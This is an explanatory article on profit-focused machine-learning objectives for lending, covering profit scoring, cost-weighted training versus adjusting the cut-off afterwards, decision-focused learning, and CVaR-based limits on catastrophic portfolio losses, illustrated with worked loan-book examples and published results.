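Expected maximum profit can differ between models with the same AUC. Verbraken and colleagues built four models with an AUC of 0.65, a 20% default rate and a 26% return on repaid loans. Their expected maximum profits ranged from 0.76% to 1.65% of the amount lent. AUC does not reflect this difference because it gives weight to cut-offs that no profit-seeking lender would choose.

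They then tested the measure on loans that a government organisation had made to very small businesses, 37,492 of them to new borrowers and 103,466 to returning ones. They used accuracy, AUC or expected maximum profit to tune the neural networks and to set each model's cut-off. The logistic regressions had nothing to tune, so the choice of measure affected only their cut-off.

| Model and borrowers | Profit using accuracy | Profit using AUC | Profit using expected maximum profit |
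|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, new | €718,304 | €719,754 | €764,680 |
| Neural network, returning | €3,751,123 | €3,662,233 | €3,781,266 |
| Logistic regression, new | €691,468 | €691,468 | €691,485 |
| Logistic regression, returning | €3,648,778 | €3,528,172 | €3,687,437 |

Expected maximum profit came first every time, but its margin over the next best method ranged from 6% to €17. In the case with the largest margin, AUC and expected maximum profit had selected the same network, so the extra €44,926 over the AUC-based method came entirely from the cut-off. The measure also needs a realistic loss distribution. When Verbraken and colleagues replaced the one they had fitted to the data with a textbook one, profit on returning borrowers fell by as much as 10%, while the measure's original gain over the accuracy-based method was 1%.

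### Predicting the return instead of default

The methods so far mostly assume the same gain and loss for every loan, but borrowers pay different interest rates and default at different times. Profit scoring accounts for these differences by training a model to predict each loan's return. A common target is the internal rate of return, the yearly interest rate at which the payments received are worth the amount lent.

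A loan's return records differences that a default label omits. *The use of profit scoring as an alternative to credit scoring systems* (Serrano-Cinca and Gutiérrez-Nieto, 2016) gives the example of three $100 loans at 10% interest on which the borrowers pay back $110, $102 and $5. The last two count as defaults, but their returns are 2% and −95%.

A defaulted loan can earn more than a repaid one. Someone who borrows $10,000 over three years at 20% pays about $372 a month. If the borrower stops after 30 payments and the lender recovers nothing more, the lender has received about $11,150, a return of roughly 8.6% a year. A 7% loan repaid in full returns only 7%. Wang and Ni (2020), in *Improving Investment Suggestions for Peer-to-Peer (P2P) Lending*, studied 1,123,895 loans from Lending Club, which matched individual investors with borrowers. Of the 219,809 loans that the platform had written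 off, 18,950 had still paid back more than the investors lent. That is about one in twelve, so default remains a strong sign of loss.

Serrano-Cinca and Gutiérrez-Nieto studied 40,901 earlier Lending Club loans, of which 11.7% failed. Car loans failed slightly less often than loans to pay off credit cards (8.8% against 9.3%) but returned less (4.5% a year against 6.3%). The platform's safest grade returned 3.8%, and the second-safest returned 4.3%. High interest did not always make up for high risk. Loans in the riskiest grade carried an average of 21% interest but lost investors 2.8% a year, and small-business loans lost 3.1%.

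They then trained models on loans made up to the end of 2011 and used each to pick the best 100 of the 13,930 loans made in the first half of 2012. The loans picked by a conventional model predicting default returned 5.98% a year, compared with 8.57% for a decision tree predicting returns and 11.92% for a regression predicting returns. Each figure is an average over only 100 loans, so five or six more total losses among the regression's picks would have erased its lead over the default model.

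Predictions of default can also improve a profit model. Wang and Ni first trained a model to predict default and then gave its output to a second model that predicted yearly return. The top 50 loans chosen this way returned about 13% a year, compared with 9% for the top 50 chosen by a model that predicted return directly. Each set contained six defaults. But Wang and Ni tuned both approaches on the same loans they used for the comparison, so both returns are probably higher than they would be on new loans.

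### Why profit is a difficult target

If every loan earned the same amount when repaid and lost the same amount on default, profit would be no harder to predict than default. Actual returns are harder to predict because they also depend on when borrowers stop paying, whether they repay early and how much the lender recovers. In Serrano-Cinca and Gutiérrez-Nieto's data, the median return was 11.2% but the mean was 3.9%, because a minority of loans lost most of their value. Their first linear regression explained 1.5% of the variation in returns.

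A regression predicting the rank of each loan's return from the rank of its interest rate explained 49% of the variation, and adding all the other information raised this only to about 50%. The 49% is less impressive than it looks, because most borrowers repay and the interest rate largely determines the order of returns among them. Ranks also don't show the size of losses, since a loan that loses everything is only one place below a loan that loses slightly less.

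Whether a lender should approve a loan can depend on the period over which it counts profit. An applicant with a 20% chance of default costs the Book B lender $240 on average. But suppose everyone who repays takes a second loan on the same terms, and only 5% of them default on it. The second loan earns $840 on average and happens 80% of the time, so the expected profit over both loans is −$240 + 0.8 × $840 = $432. The lender should refuse this applicant if it counts one loan and approve if it counts two. This depends on the forecast for the second loan, because the two loans together would lose money on average if more than 12.5% of returning borrowers defaulted. Returning borrowers are often safer than new ones. In Verbraken and colleagues' data, 20% of loans to returning borrowers defaulted, compared with 31% of loans to new borrowers.

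*Mindsets and Management* (2025) reports that two large financial-technology companies described a customer's "lifetime value", the total profit expected over the whole relationship, as a key part of their credit assessment. Late fees can add to that value, so a model trained on it may favour people who pay late over people who pay on time. Interviewees associated late fees and larger loans more often with men, so using lifetime value could put women at a disadvantage even when they are no riskier.

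### When the price changes the risk

According to the break-even formula, a lender could always make a risky borrower worthwhile by charging more if the probability of default stayed the same when the price went up. For example, raising Book B's gain from $1,200 to $1,800 lifts the threshold from 16.7% to 23.1%.

Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss (1981), in *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information*, gave two reasons why raising interest rates might not raise a lender's profit. Higher rates can drive away safe borrowers, who expect to pay the interest in full, while riskier ones stay. They can also lead people who have borrowed to take bigger gambles, since a modest success would leave them little after interest. A lender's profit may therefore peak at some interest rate and fall beyond it, in which case refusing some applicants is more profitable than charging them more.

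Suppose Book B's 100 borrowers are really 50 people with a 2% chance of default and 50 with a 14% chance, and the lender cannot tell them apart. The average is still 8%, and the book earns $62,400. If the lender raises its gain per repaid loan to $1,800, a model trained on past loans forecasts a profit of $117,600. But if the higher price drives away the 50 safe borrowers, the remaining 50 loans default at a rate of 14% and the lender earns $35,400. The model's 8% was correct for the people who borrowed at the old price, and no individual has become riskier.

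Ordinary loan records are poor evidence of whether higher interest rates cause defaults. In Serrano-Cinca and Gutiérrez-Nieto's data, failed loans had an average interest rate of 12.75%, compared with 11.14% for the rest. But Lending Club charged more to borrowers it considered risky, so a gap would appear even if interest rates had no effect on default.

Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, separated the effects with a field experiment. A South African lender mailed about 58,000 former clients offers with randomly chosen interest rates. After some clients accepted, the lender surprised a random selection of them with a lower rate than advertised. Comparing people who received the same final rate after responding to different offers shows whether high-rate offers attract riskier borrowers, while comparing people who responded to the same offer but received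 different final rates shows whether the rate itself affects repayment. The lender also promised randomly chosen borrowers good rates on future loans if they kept up their payments. Karlan and Zinman found strong evidence that borrowers' incentives affected whether they repaid, and weaker evidence that high-rate offers attracted riskier borrowers. The experiment covered only former clients of one lender. First-time applicants, about whom a lender knows less, might respond differently.

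Serrano-Cinca and Gutiérrez-Nieto suggest that lending platforms use profit scores to set interest rates. A platform that did so would need evidence like Karlan and Zinman's, because data on past loans show how each borrower behaved at only one interest rate.

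## Should the costs of errors go into training or be applied afterwards?

A lender can account for the costs of its errors either after training or during it. It can train a model to predict accurate probabilities of default, then approve every applicant whose probability is below the break-even threshold. Or it can weight the training loss so that errors about defaulters count for more, then approve everyone the model rates as more likely to repay than to default. Given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, both methods approve the same people. In practice they can differ, and weighting has done worse in tests with large neural networks but better in some tests with simple models.

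### Why the routes agree in principle

At Book B's prices, approving a defaulter costs $6,000 and refusing a good borrower forgoes $1,200, a ratio of 5 to 1. Cost-weighted training multiplies the log loss on each defaulter by 5, much as if the lender had put five copies of every defaulter into the data. For a borrower with a true default probability of p, the expected charge for predicting q becomes

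−5p ln(q) − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

which is lowest at

q = 5p / (5p + 1 − p)

The best prediction is now higher than the true probability. It is 30% for a borrower whose true risk is 8%, and 56% for one whose true risk is 20%. It reaches 50% when the true risk is 16.7%, which is Book B's break-even threshold. Refusing everyone above 50% on the weighted model therefore means refusing everyone above 16.7% on the unweighted one. The lender can also convert the best prediction, q, back to the true probability, p, using p = q / [q + 5(1 − q)].

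Experiments in *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) suggest that the choice can matter, and that weighting errors by cost in training can make a model worse even by the cost-weighted measure. The paper recounts earlier work suggesting that the choice matters little. Elkan conjectured this in 2001, and a 2022 comparison by Vanderschueren and colleagues found that including the costs in the decision was more important than the stage at which they were included.

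### Weighted training can lose on its own measure

Autor and colleagues trained deep neural networks to find diseases in chest X-rays, and vision transformers (a newer kind of network) to sort the small photographs in two standard collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In most tests they made one class, such as pneumonia, 99 times as important as any other, but in one X-ray test they weighted every class by its rarity. They trained each model five times with the weights in the loss and five times without. They then adjusted the unweighted models' predictions using the general version of the formula above, and scored both sets of models on new images.

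| Class given extra weight | Weighted loss, weighted training | Weighted loss, adjusted afterwards | Decision score, weighted training | Decision score, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | **0.749** | 0.292 | **0.309** |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | **0.383** | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | **0.211** | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | **0.347** | 0.355 | **0.363** |
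| X-ray classes by rarity | 0.723 | **0.696** | 0.125 | **0.130** |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | **0.024** | 0.988 | **0.989** |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | **0.159** | 0.960 | **0.969** |

Lower losses and higher decision scores are better. The decision score counts correct final labels, weighted by importance.

Adjusting afterwards gave a lower average weighted loss in all seven tests. The reduction was 7% for pneumonia and 27% for cats, although the loss on cats was already tiny. In every test except infiltration, the worst of the five adjusted runs beat the best of the five weighted ones. Final decisions improved less, by about 6% for pneumonia, 0.1% for cats and not at all for two of the lung and heart conditions. A lender that only approves or refuses should therefore expect less benefit than the reductions in loss suggest.

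Autor and colleagues scaled the weights so that a model that had learned nothing from the images would start with the same loss under both schemes. This makes it unlikely that the weighted models did worse because their training steps were the wrong size. They also report each run at the point in training where it did best on the test images, which makes both methods look better than they are but gives neither an obvious advantage.

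Unweighted models without the adjustment did significantly worse on the weighted measures than models trained with weights, so the results don't justify ignoring costs.

### How heavy weights can weaken learning

In Autor and colleagues' explanation, a loss function shapes both the prediction a model makes given what it has learned and how much the model gains by learning more. Weighting errors by their costs during training gets the prediction right but can reduce the gain from learning more.

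With two classes, let w be the weight on the important class and 1 − w the weight on the other. If the model has learned enough about an image to put the probability of the important class at p, its best prediction is

q = wp / [wp + (1 − w)(1 − p)]

With weights of 99 to 1, the model predicts 96.1% when p is 20%, 99.0% when p is 50% and 99.7% when p is 80%, so its prediction barely changes across a wide range of p.

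The expected loss that remains after the best prediction is

L(p) = −wp ln(q) − (1 − w)(1 − p) ln(1 − q)

and its slope, as p changes, is

−w ln(q) + (1 − w) ln(1 − q)

The slope has no term for the change in q because q already minimises the loss, so a small change in q has no first-order effect on it. With equal weights, the slope runs from 0.69 at p = 20% to −0.69 at p = 80%. With weights of 99 to 1, it runs only from 0.007 to −0.057. The less the slope changes, the less the loss falls when the model learns to tell cases apart.

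Suppose a model gives every image in a group a probability of 50%, but a better model would split the group into equal halves with probabilities of 20% and 80%. Learning to make this split lowers the expected loss by 28% if the two kinds of error are weighted equally, but by only 15% if they are weighted 99 to 1. Multiplying both weights by ten would not change these percentages.

The effect reverses at low probabilities, as Autor and colleagues acknowledge. With weights of 99 to 1, the break-even probability is 1%. Splitting a group with a probability of 1% into halves with probabilities of 0.5% and 1.5% lowers the loss by 5.0% with the weights and 2.4% without them. Heavy weights favour learning about cases close to the cut-off, at the expense of the rest. Only 0.3% of the training X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, so many images probably had a true risk in the range where weighting helps.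 The two-class argument therefore can't fully explain the pneumonia result.

Weighting may also hurt for a simpler reason. With a weight of 99, those 0.3% of images carry about 23% of the total weight, so training depends heavily on the peculiarities of a few patients. Autor and colleagues consider a related statistical result, that unweighted estimates are more precise when every observation is equally noisy. They reject it as an explanation because unweighted models should then do better even without the adjustment, and those models don't. But imprecise estimates and a missing cost adjustment are separate problems, so an unweighted model could have more precise estimates and still do badly without the adjustment.

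For the lender, the distortion should be much smaller. At Book B's ratio of 5 to 1, splitting the 50% group lowers the loss by 25%, close to the 28% reduction without weights.

Results with less extreme costs are mixed. In *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, Kang and Mussmann (2026) gave each example its own cost, so that mistakes on clear-cut cases counted for more than mistakes on borderline ones. They scored each model by the share of the total possible cost that its errors incurred. Weighting the training loss by these costs lowered that share from 4.2% to 3.6% for spotting injured turkeys and raised it from 10.4% to 11.1% for telling wild plants from cultivated ones, but the margins of error overlapped in both cases. It made little difference for identifying toxic comments or high blood pressure. The clearest gain, from 0.50% to 0.40%, came on artificial data in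 which the inputs almost completely determined the cost.

Kang and Mussmann suggest that weighting helps when a model can predict from its inputs which errors will be expensive. They also cite a 2019 finding by Byrd and Lipton that the effect of weights fades as training continues if a very flexible network can separate the classes perfectly. A lender knows the size and interest rate of each loan in advance, so it can partly predict what an error will cost. But it can also use that information to calculate a separate threshold for each loan without using weights.

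### A model can be too simple for the probabilities but not for the decision

Lenders often use simple models because staff and regulators need to understand them. In *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency*, Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe (2025) prove a result that supports including error costs in training for such models. A model may be able to separate the applicants who should be approved from those who should be refused, even if it can't represent the true probabilities. Training it to predict probabilities can then produce scores that no cut-off will divide correctly.

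Their example is abstract, but it has a natural reading in lending. Let x₁ be the amount by which a household overspends, negative if it saves, and let x₂ be its income, in units that run from 0 to 1. Half of all borrowers default. At any given income, overspending follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of x₂, centred on x₂ for defaulters and on −x₂ for borrowers who repay. Comparing the heights of the two curves gives the log odds of default (the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment):

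[(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²] / (2x₂²) = 2x₁ / x₂

Risk depends on overspending relative to income. With a threshold of α, the lender should refuse when 2x₁/x₂ is above ln[α / (1 − α)], or equivalently when

x₁ > ½ ln[α / (1 − α)] × x₂

At Book B's threshold of one in six, this means refusing when x₁ is above −0.80x₂. That boundary is a straight line whose slope depends on the lender's costs.

A linear model sets the log odds to ax₁ + bx₂, so its decision boundary can be any straight line through the origin, but it cannot compute a ratio. Trained without weights, it ends up with b = 0, because defaulters and good borrowers are mirror images of each other at every income and income therefore adds nothing to a linear score. The model ranks applicants by overspending alone, and the lender can only choose how much overspending to accept.

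An applicant with x₁ = −0.5 and x₂ = 1 has a true risk of 27%, and one with x₁ = −0.3 and x₂ = 0.2 has a true risk of 5%, so the lender should refuse the first and approve the second. The unweighted model rates the second as riskier because the second applicant's household saves less in absolute terms, so any cut-off that refuses the first also refuses the second.

According to *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025), a lender that has only a model's score can do no better than recalibrate the score and then apply the threshold implied by the lender's costs. This corrects scores that are too high or too low, but it cannot separate people who have different risks but the same score.

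Cost-sensitive training can find the slope of the best boundary. Finocchiaro and colleagues prove this for a family of losses that includes the weighted hinge loss, provided the model can represent that boundary and some technical conditions hold. Hinge loss is zero when a score is on the correct side of zero by at least a set margin, and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. The best score under it only indicates "refuse" or "approve", which a simple model can represent more easily than an exact probability.

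Weighting the log loss, the more common method, does not guarantee this. In another of their examples, there are four kinds of case and the cut-off is 30%. A linear model could decide all four correctly, but the one with the lowest weighted log loss puts a kind with a true probability of 42% below the cut-off. That kind makes up only 5% of cases, and fitting it worse lets the model fit the more common kinds better.

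On real data they fitted linear models to samples of 500 cases and averaged the results over 100 runs. The figures below are costs per case, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Log loss | Log loss, cut-off tuned | Weighted log loss | Hinge-type loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial example | 0.412 | 0.395 | 0.364 | **0.353** |
| German credit | 0.796 | 0.685 | 0.627 | **0.625** |
| Student performance | 0.785 | 0.841 | **0.782** | 0.792 |
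| Diabetes | 0.726 | 0.741 | 0.746 | **0.716** |

The German credit data have the same 5-to-1 cost ratio as Book B. If refusing a good customer costs $1,200, the hinge-type loss saves about $72 per applicant compared with tuning the cut-off. The student and diabetes tasks have three possible outcomes instead of two, and the differences between the best methods on those tasks are well within the margin of error.

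The hinge-type loss has less of an advantage over tuning the cut-off when there is more data or the model is bigger. With 1,000 German credit cases, it saved about $65 per applicant for a linear model but only about $7 for a four-layer neural network. With the full diabetes data, tuning the cut-off gave a linear model its lowest cost. The neural network on the diabetes data was an exception, with a cost of 0.652 under the hinge-type loss and 0.754 with a tuned cut-off. But the network trained on log loss did worse than the linear model trained the same way (0.655), which suggests a problem with the network's training more than a benefit of flexibility.

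These findings are compatible with those of Autor and colleagues, whose large networks were limited mainly by what they could learn from the images. A linear model on two variables is limited by the narrow range of functions it can represent, so its few parameters have to be fitted for accuracy near the decision threshold.

### Training on the cost of decisions

Decision-focused learning trains a predictor directly on the cost of the decisions its predictions lead to. It is most useful when decisions affect one another, as when a lender has a fixed budget, because then no single threshold fits every applicant.

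Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, define the loss that much of this work uses. Let c be the true costs, ĉ the predicted costs, and w*(ĉ) the decision that would be best if the predictions were right. The "smart predict-then-optimize", or SPO, loss is

c · w*(ĉ) − c · w*(c)

which is the cost of the decision actually made, minus the cost of the best one. Suppose a lender can fund only one of two loans, which would earn $840 and $1,128. A model that forecasts $800 and $700 is fairly accurate but picks the worse loan, so its SPO loss is $288. A model that forecasts $3,000 and $4,000 is wildly wrong and has a loss of zero.

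Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, illustrates the idea with a driver choosing between two routes. One always costs 1. The cost of the other depends on conditions such as weather, summarised by a number x between 0 and 8, and follows a curve that crosses 1 at about x = 1. The straight line that best fits the data by squared error crosses 1 at about x = 4, so a driver who relies on it takes the wrong route whenever x is between 1 and 4. A different line fits the data much worse but leads to nearly perfect choices, because it crosses 1 in the right place.

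The example also suggests which data to collect. Observations above x = 4 improve the fit but hardly affect the choice of route, while those near x = 1 help locate the crossing. Similarly, a lender that approves some applicants at random to learn about them would improve its decisions most by choosing them from those near its threshold.

A model trained this way may be useless for anything else. In a similar two-route example, Elmachtoub and Grigas found lines that led to no wrong choices on the training data but came nowhere near fitting it. Any pair of lines that crossed in the right narrow range would have done equally well. A lender could not set reserves or interest rates from such forecasts. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest mixing the SPO loss with squared error to keep the predictions sensible.

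The SPO loss is also hard to minimise because, like a count of wrong decisions, it changes only in jumps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore train on a substitute called SPO+, which is never lower than the SPO loss and slopes down towards its own minimum. They prove that minimising either loss gives the same result if the costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their average.

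Loans are far from meeting that condition. For a Book B loan with a forecast profit of f, the SPO+ penalty is 1,200 − 2f if the borrower repays and 6,000 + 2f if the borrower defaults, or zero where those figures are negative. The lender loses $240 on average on an applicant with a 20% chance of default. Forecasting that loss correctly gives an average penalty of 2,448, while forecasting a profit of $600 gives 1,440, the lowest possible. A flexible model trained on SPO+ would therefore approve this applicant, and everyone else with a risk below 50%. The weighted hinge loss, which multiplies the penalty for each error by the error's cost, gives the correct cut-off of 16.7%.

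Decision-focused learning is worth this trouble mainly when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data, as when a straight line is fitted to a curved relationship. In simulated route-planning problems, Elmachtoub and Grigas found that the advantage of SPO+ grew with misspecification. When the true relationship was highly nonlinear, a linear model trained on SPO+ beat a random forest, a much more flexible method, trained in the usual way.

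Liu explains that when the model is well specified, decision-focused learning tends to need more data to do as well as training for accurate predictions, because converting predictions into decisions discards information. If default follows a logistic formula, for example, the repayment records of very safe borrowers help to estimate its coefficients, which improves predictions for borderline applicants too. A loss that responds only to changed decisions makes little use of those records.

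### A lender whose costs keep changing

A lender's costs can change faster than it can train and approve a new model. Suppose the price of repossessed goods falls and a default on Book B's terms now costs $8,000 instead of $6,000. The break-even threshold drops from 16.7% to 13.0%, and a loan to someone with a 14% chance of default goes from earning $192 on average to losing $88. A lender with accurate probabilities can start refusing such applicants the same day. A lender whose model outputs only "approve" or "refuse", based on the old costs, will keep approving them at an average loss of $88 each until it has trained a replacement.

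Perez-Lebel and colleagues list this as a main advantage of applying costs afterwards, along with cases where nobody knows the costs at training time or the model is too expensive to retrain. Finocchiaro and colleagues also concede the point for costs that are unknown or that differ between the people using the predictions. The case of differing costs includes any lender with more than one product, which would need a separate cost-sensitive model for each.

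A model trained on weighted log loss is easier to adapt to new costs than one that outputs only decisions, because the lender can convert its predictions back into probabilities and apply the new costs to those. But the old weights determined where the model fitted the data closely, and that fit becomes less useful the further the threshold moves.

Such a lender should normally train a reasonably flexible model on log loss, check its calibration around the thresholds it expects to use, and recalculate those thresholds whenever prices or recoveries change. It can still use costs when choosing between finished models. *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (2026) tests a version of this on a classifier that judges each case by its most similar past cases, when staff can act on only a limited number of alerts. The classifier did better when the number of past cases was chosen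 with that limit in mind than when the number was chosen first and the cut-off was set afterwards.

The case for putting costs into training is strongest for a lender that must use a short scorecard and whose prices and recoveries rarely change. Even then, the lender should compare the result with an unweighted scorecard that has a tuned cut-off, measuring both in dollars on loans that were not used to build either model.

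## How can an objective take account of rare, catastrophic losses?

An objective can take account of rare disasters if it scores a lender's worst years separately from its average year. The usual score is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss across the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. A lender can minimise CVaR, weigh it against expected profit or set a limit on it. All three depend on an estimate of how often borrowers default together, and ordinary loan records contain little evidence of this.

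### What the average leaves out

Book C's mean profit of $84,000 a year includes the years when the employer fails (0.95 × $120,000 − 0.05 × $600,000). But a $600,000 loss once in twenty years lowers the mean by the same amount as a $30,000 loss every year. A lender with $300,000 of its own money could pay $30,000 a year out of income, but a $600,000 loss would bankrupt it, leaving it no chance to earn the money back. If it pays out its profits each year, it has a 40% chance of going bankrupt within ten years.

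Book B has no such years. Each default costs the lender $6,000 plus the $1,200 it would have gained, so in a year with k defaults it earns $120,000 − $7,200k. Because the borrowers default independently, the binomial formula gives the chance of exactly k defaults as (100 choose k) × 0.08ᵏ × 0.92¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ.

| Defaults in the year | Chance | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 2.76% | $26,400 |
| 14 | 1.49% | $19,200 |
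| 15 | 0.74% | $12,000 |
| 16 | 0.34% | $4,800 |
| 17 or more | 0.24% | −$6,700 on average |

Years with 14 or more defaults make up 2.8% of all years. The other 2.2% needed to fill the worst 5% comes from years with 13 defaults. The average over this worst 5% is 14.02 defaults, which gives a profit of about $19,000. Book C loses $600,000 in each of its worst 5% of years, so its average over them is also a loss of $600,000.

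### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, define value-at-risk (VaR) and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) for a chosen probability β, often 95%. VaR is the smallest amount that the loss has probability β of not exceeding. CVaR is the average of the losses above that amount. In the table below, a negative loss is a profit.

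| Book | 95% VaR | 95% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| B | −$26,400 | −$19,000 |
| C | −$120,000 | $600,000 |
| C, split between two employers | $240,000 | $258,000 |

Book C looks safer than Book B by VaR because it earns $120,000 in exactly 95% of years, and VaR does not depend on what happens in the other 5%. If the employer's chance of failing rose from 5% to 5.1%, Book C's VaR would jump to a $600,000 loss, but its CVaR would not change.

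VaR can also penalise a lender for spreading its risk. In the last row, half of Book C's borrowers work for one employer and half for another, and each employer has an independent 5% chance of failing. The mean profit is unchanged. The chance of losing $600,000 falls from 5% to 0.25%, but the chance that at least one employer fails rises to 9.75%, and a single failure costs the lender $240,000. VaR therefore gets worse, while CVaR improves by more than half.

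The choice of risk measure matters much more when a loan book produces many small gains and an occasional huge loss, because its results then look nothing like a bell curve. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that if losses did follow a bell curve, minimising VaR, CVaR or variance would select the same portfolio, provided that a minimum required return is what stops the investor from reducing risk further.

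### The formula that makes CVaR trainable

CVaR is awkward to minimise from its definition, because the cut-off for the worst 5% moves whenever the lender changes the book. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that CVaR is the lowest value, over all possible cut-offs a, of

a + E[max(L − a, 0)] / (1 − β)

where L is the year's loss and E is the average over years. They proved this for losses that vary continuously. As Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, note, the formula also holds for losses that come in steps, such as those from a count of defaults. At β = 95%, dividing by 0.05 multiplies the average excess by 20. Three trial cut-offs for Book B show how it works.

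| Trial cut-off | a | Average excess over a | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 defaults | −$33,600 | $771 | −$18,200 |
| 13 defaults | −$26,400 | $369 | **−$19,000** |
| 14 defaults | −$19,200 | $166 | −$15,900 |

The lowest value is Book B's CVaR, and the cut-off that produces it is Book B's VaR, so one search finds both.

A training program can treat *a* as one more adjustable number and use gradient descent on the formula, since the rest is an average over recorded or simulated years. At each step, years with losses below *a* have no effect on the book, and years with losses above it count 20 times as much as usual. If the lender is choosing how many dollars to put into each loan, the formula is also convex, or bowl-shaped, so the search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. VaR can have many such solutions. The guarantee does not extend to neural networks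 or all-or-nothing approvals, although gradient descent can still use the formula to train a neural network.

### As the objective, a penalty or a limit

A lender that minimised CVaR alone would choose Book B, which is profitable on average even in its worst years. But if only Books A and C were available, it would make no loans, because lending nothing has a CVaR of zero and Book A's is $13,600. Rockafellar and Uryasev avoid this by minimising CVaR among portfolios that reach a minimum average return. The lender must set that minimum carefully, because $50,000 a year leads to Book B, while $70,000 leaves only Book C.

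Another option is to maximise mean profit minus w times CVaR, where w is a weight the lender chooses. Book B then scores $62,400 + $19,000w and Book C scores $84,000 − $600,000w, so Book B scores higher if w is above about 0.035. But as with any penalty, a large enough gain can outweigh the CVaR term. With w at 0.1, Book C would score higher again if its gain per repaid loan rose from $1,200 to $1,650, and it would still lose $600,000 one year in twenty.

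Bhargava, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Loan Portfolio Optimization with Variational Quantum Algorithms*, choose among 2,012 microfinance borrowers using a penalty that gives equal weight to expected loss and to the covariance between borrowers' losses (a measure of how two borrowers' losses vary together). The two quantities were on very different scales, so they took the square root of each covariance and kept its sign, which they acknowledge is not a standard risk measure. Equal weights therefore have no clear meaning in terms of risk. Their monthly "losses" are also forecasts, equal to the amount outstanding times the predicted chance of default, so two borrowers paying down similar loans over the same 26 months would appear related even if they defaulted independently.

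The lender can instead maximise mean profit subject to a limit on CVaR. With a limit of $50,000, Books A and B qualify, and the lender chooses Book B because its mean profit is higher. No interest rate would make Book C acceptable as long as it could still lose $600,000. *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* (Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev, 2002) extends the formula to this case and allows several limits at once. For example, a lender could cap the average loss at $50,000 in the worst 5% of years and at $200,000 in the worst 1%.

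A limit on risk usually suits a lender best, because the lender can use its own capital to guide where it sets the limit. However, the objective then doesn't reward reducing risk below that limit.

### Why no score for a single loan is enough

Two applicants want a loan on Book C's terms. Each has a 5% chance of default, so a perfectly accurate default model would give them the same score, but their loans would affect the book's CVaR differently. One applicant works for the employer that the whole of Book C depends on. Lending to that applicant raises CVaR by $6,000, because the loan defaults in exactly the years when all the others do. The other applicant's risk is unrelated to the employer, so that loan earns $840 on average even in the bad years and lowers CVaR by $840.

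Applying CVaR to individual predictions does not solve this. When a prediction counts only as right or wrong, CVaR selects the model with the fewest errors, as do the many other criteria mentioned earlier. For example, if a model misclassifies 3% of applicants, the worst 5% of cases include all of its mistakes and have an error rate of 3/5, or 60%, so making fewer mistakes improves both measures. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, got around this on four benchmark datasets by using classifiers that answer partly at random. Making loan decisions this way would spread the risk of being misjudged more evenly among applicants, but it would not make them less likely to default together.

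With a graded measure such as log loss, applying CVaR to predictions changes the model but makes its probabilities inaccurate. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik et al., 2026) gives an example in which two outcomes have chances of 80% and 20%, and only log loss above 0.5 counts. The best predictions are then 61% and 39%. If the less likely outcome is default, the model predicts nearly twice the borrower's true risk. With the same cut-off, 39% is also the best prediction for a borrower whose true risk is 5%, so the lender could not tell the two borrowers apart. To limit catastrophic losses, the lender should apply CVaR to the money the whole loan book loses in a year and keep training its default model for accuracy.

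### How a shared downturn changes the book

Few lenders depend on one employer, but all of them depend on the economy. The one-factor model is the standard way to represent this. It gives each borrower a financial-health score

√ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × e

where Z is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and e is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a standard bell curve. The correlation, ρ, determines how much of the score is shared. A borrower defaults if the score falls below a level set to give the right long-run default rate, p.

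In a large book, individual luck averages out, so the economy determines the share of borrowers who default. The share exceeded only in the worst 1 − β of years is

Φ{[Φ⁻¹(p) + √ρ × Φ⁻¹(β)] / √(1 − ρ)}

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) traces this result to Oldrich Vasicek, who extended Robert Merton's model of a single company's default to a whole portfolio. The committee sets international standards for banks and built the formula into its capital rules.

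For borrowers with Book B's 8% chance of default, Φ⁻¹(p) is −1.405. With a correlation of 0.15 and a 1-in-20 year, the second term is 0.387 × 1.645 = 0.637. The two terms add up to −0.768, and dividing by √0.85, or 0.922, gives −0.833. Φ(−0.833) is about 20%.

| Year | Share of borrowers who default | Profit per 100 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 6% | $74,000 |
| Worst 1 in 20 | 20% | −$26,000 |
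| Worst 1 in 100 | 29% | −$90,000 |
| Worst 1 in 1,000 | 41% | −$176,000 |

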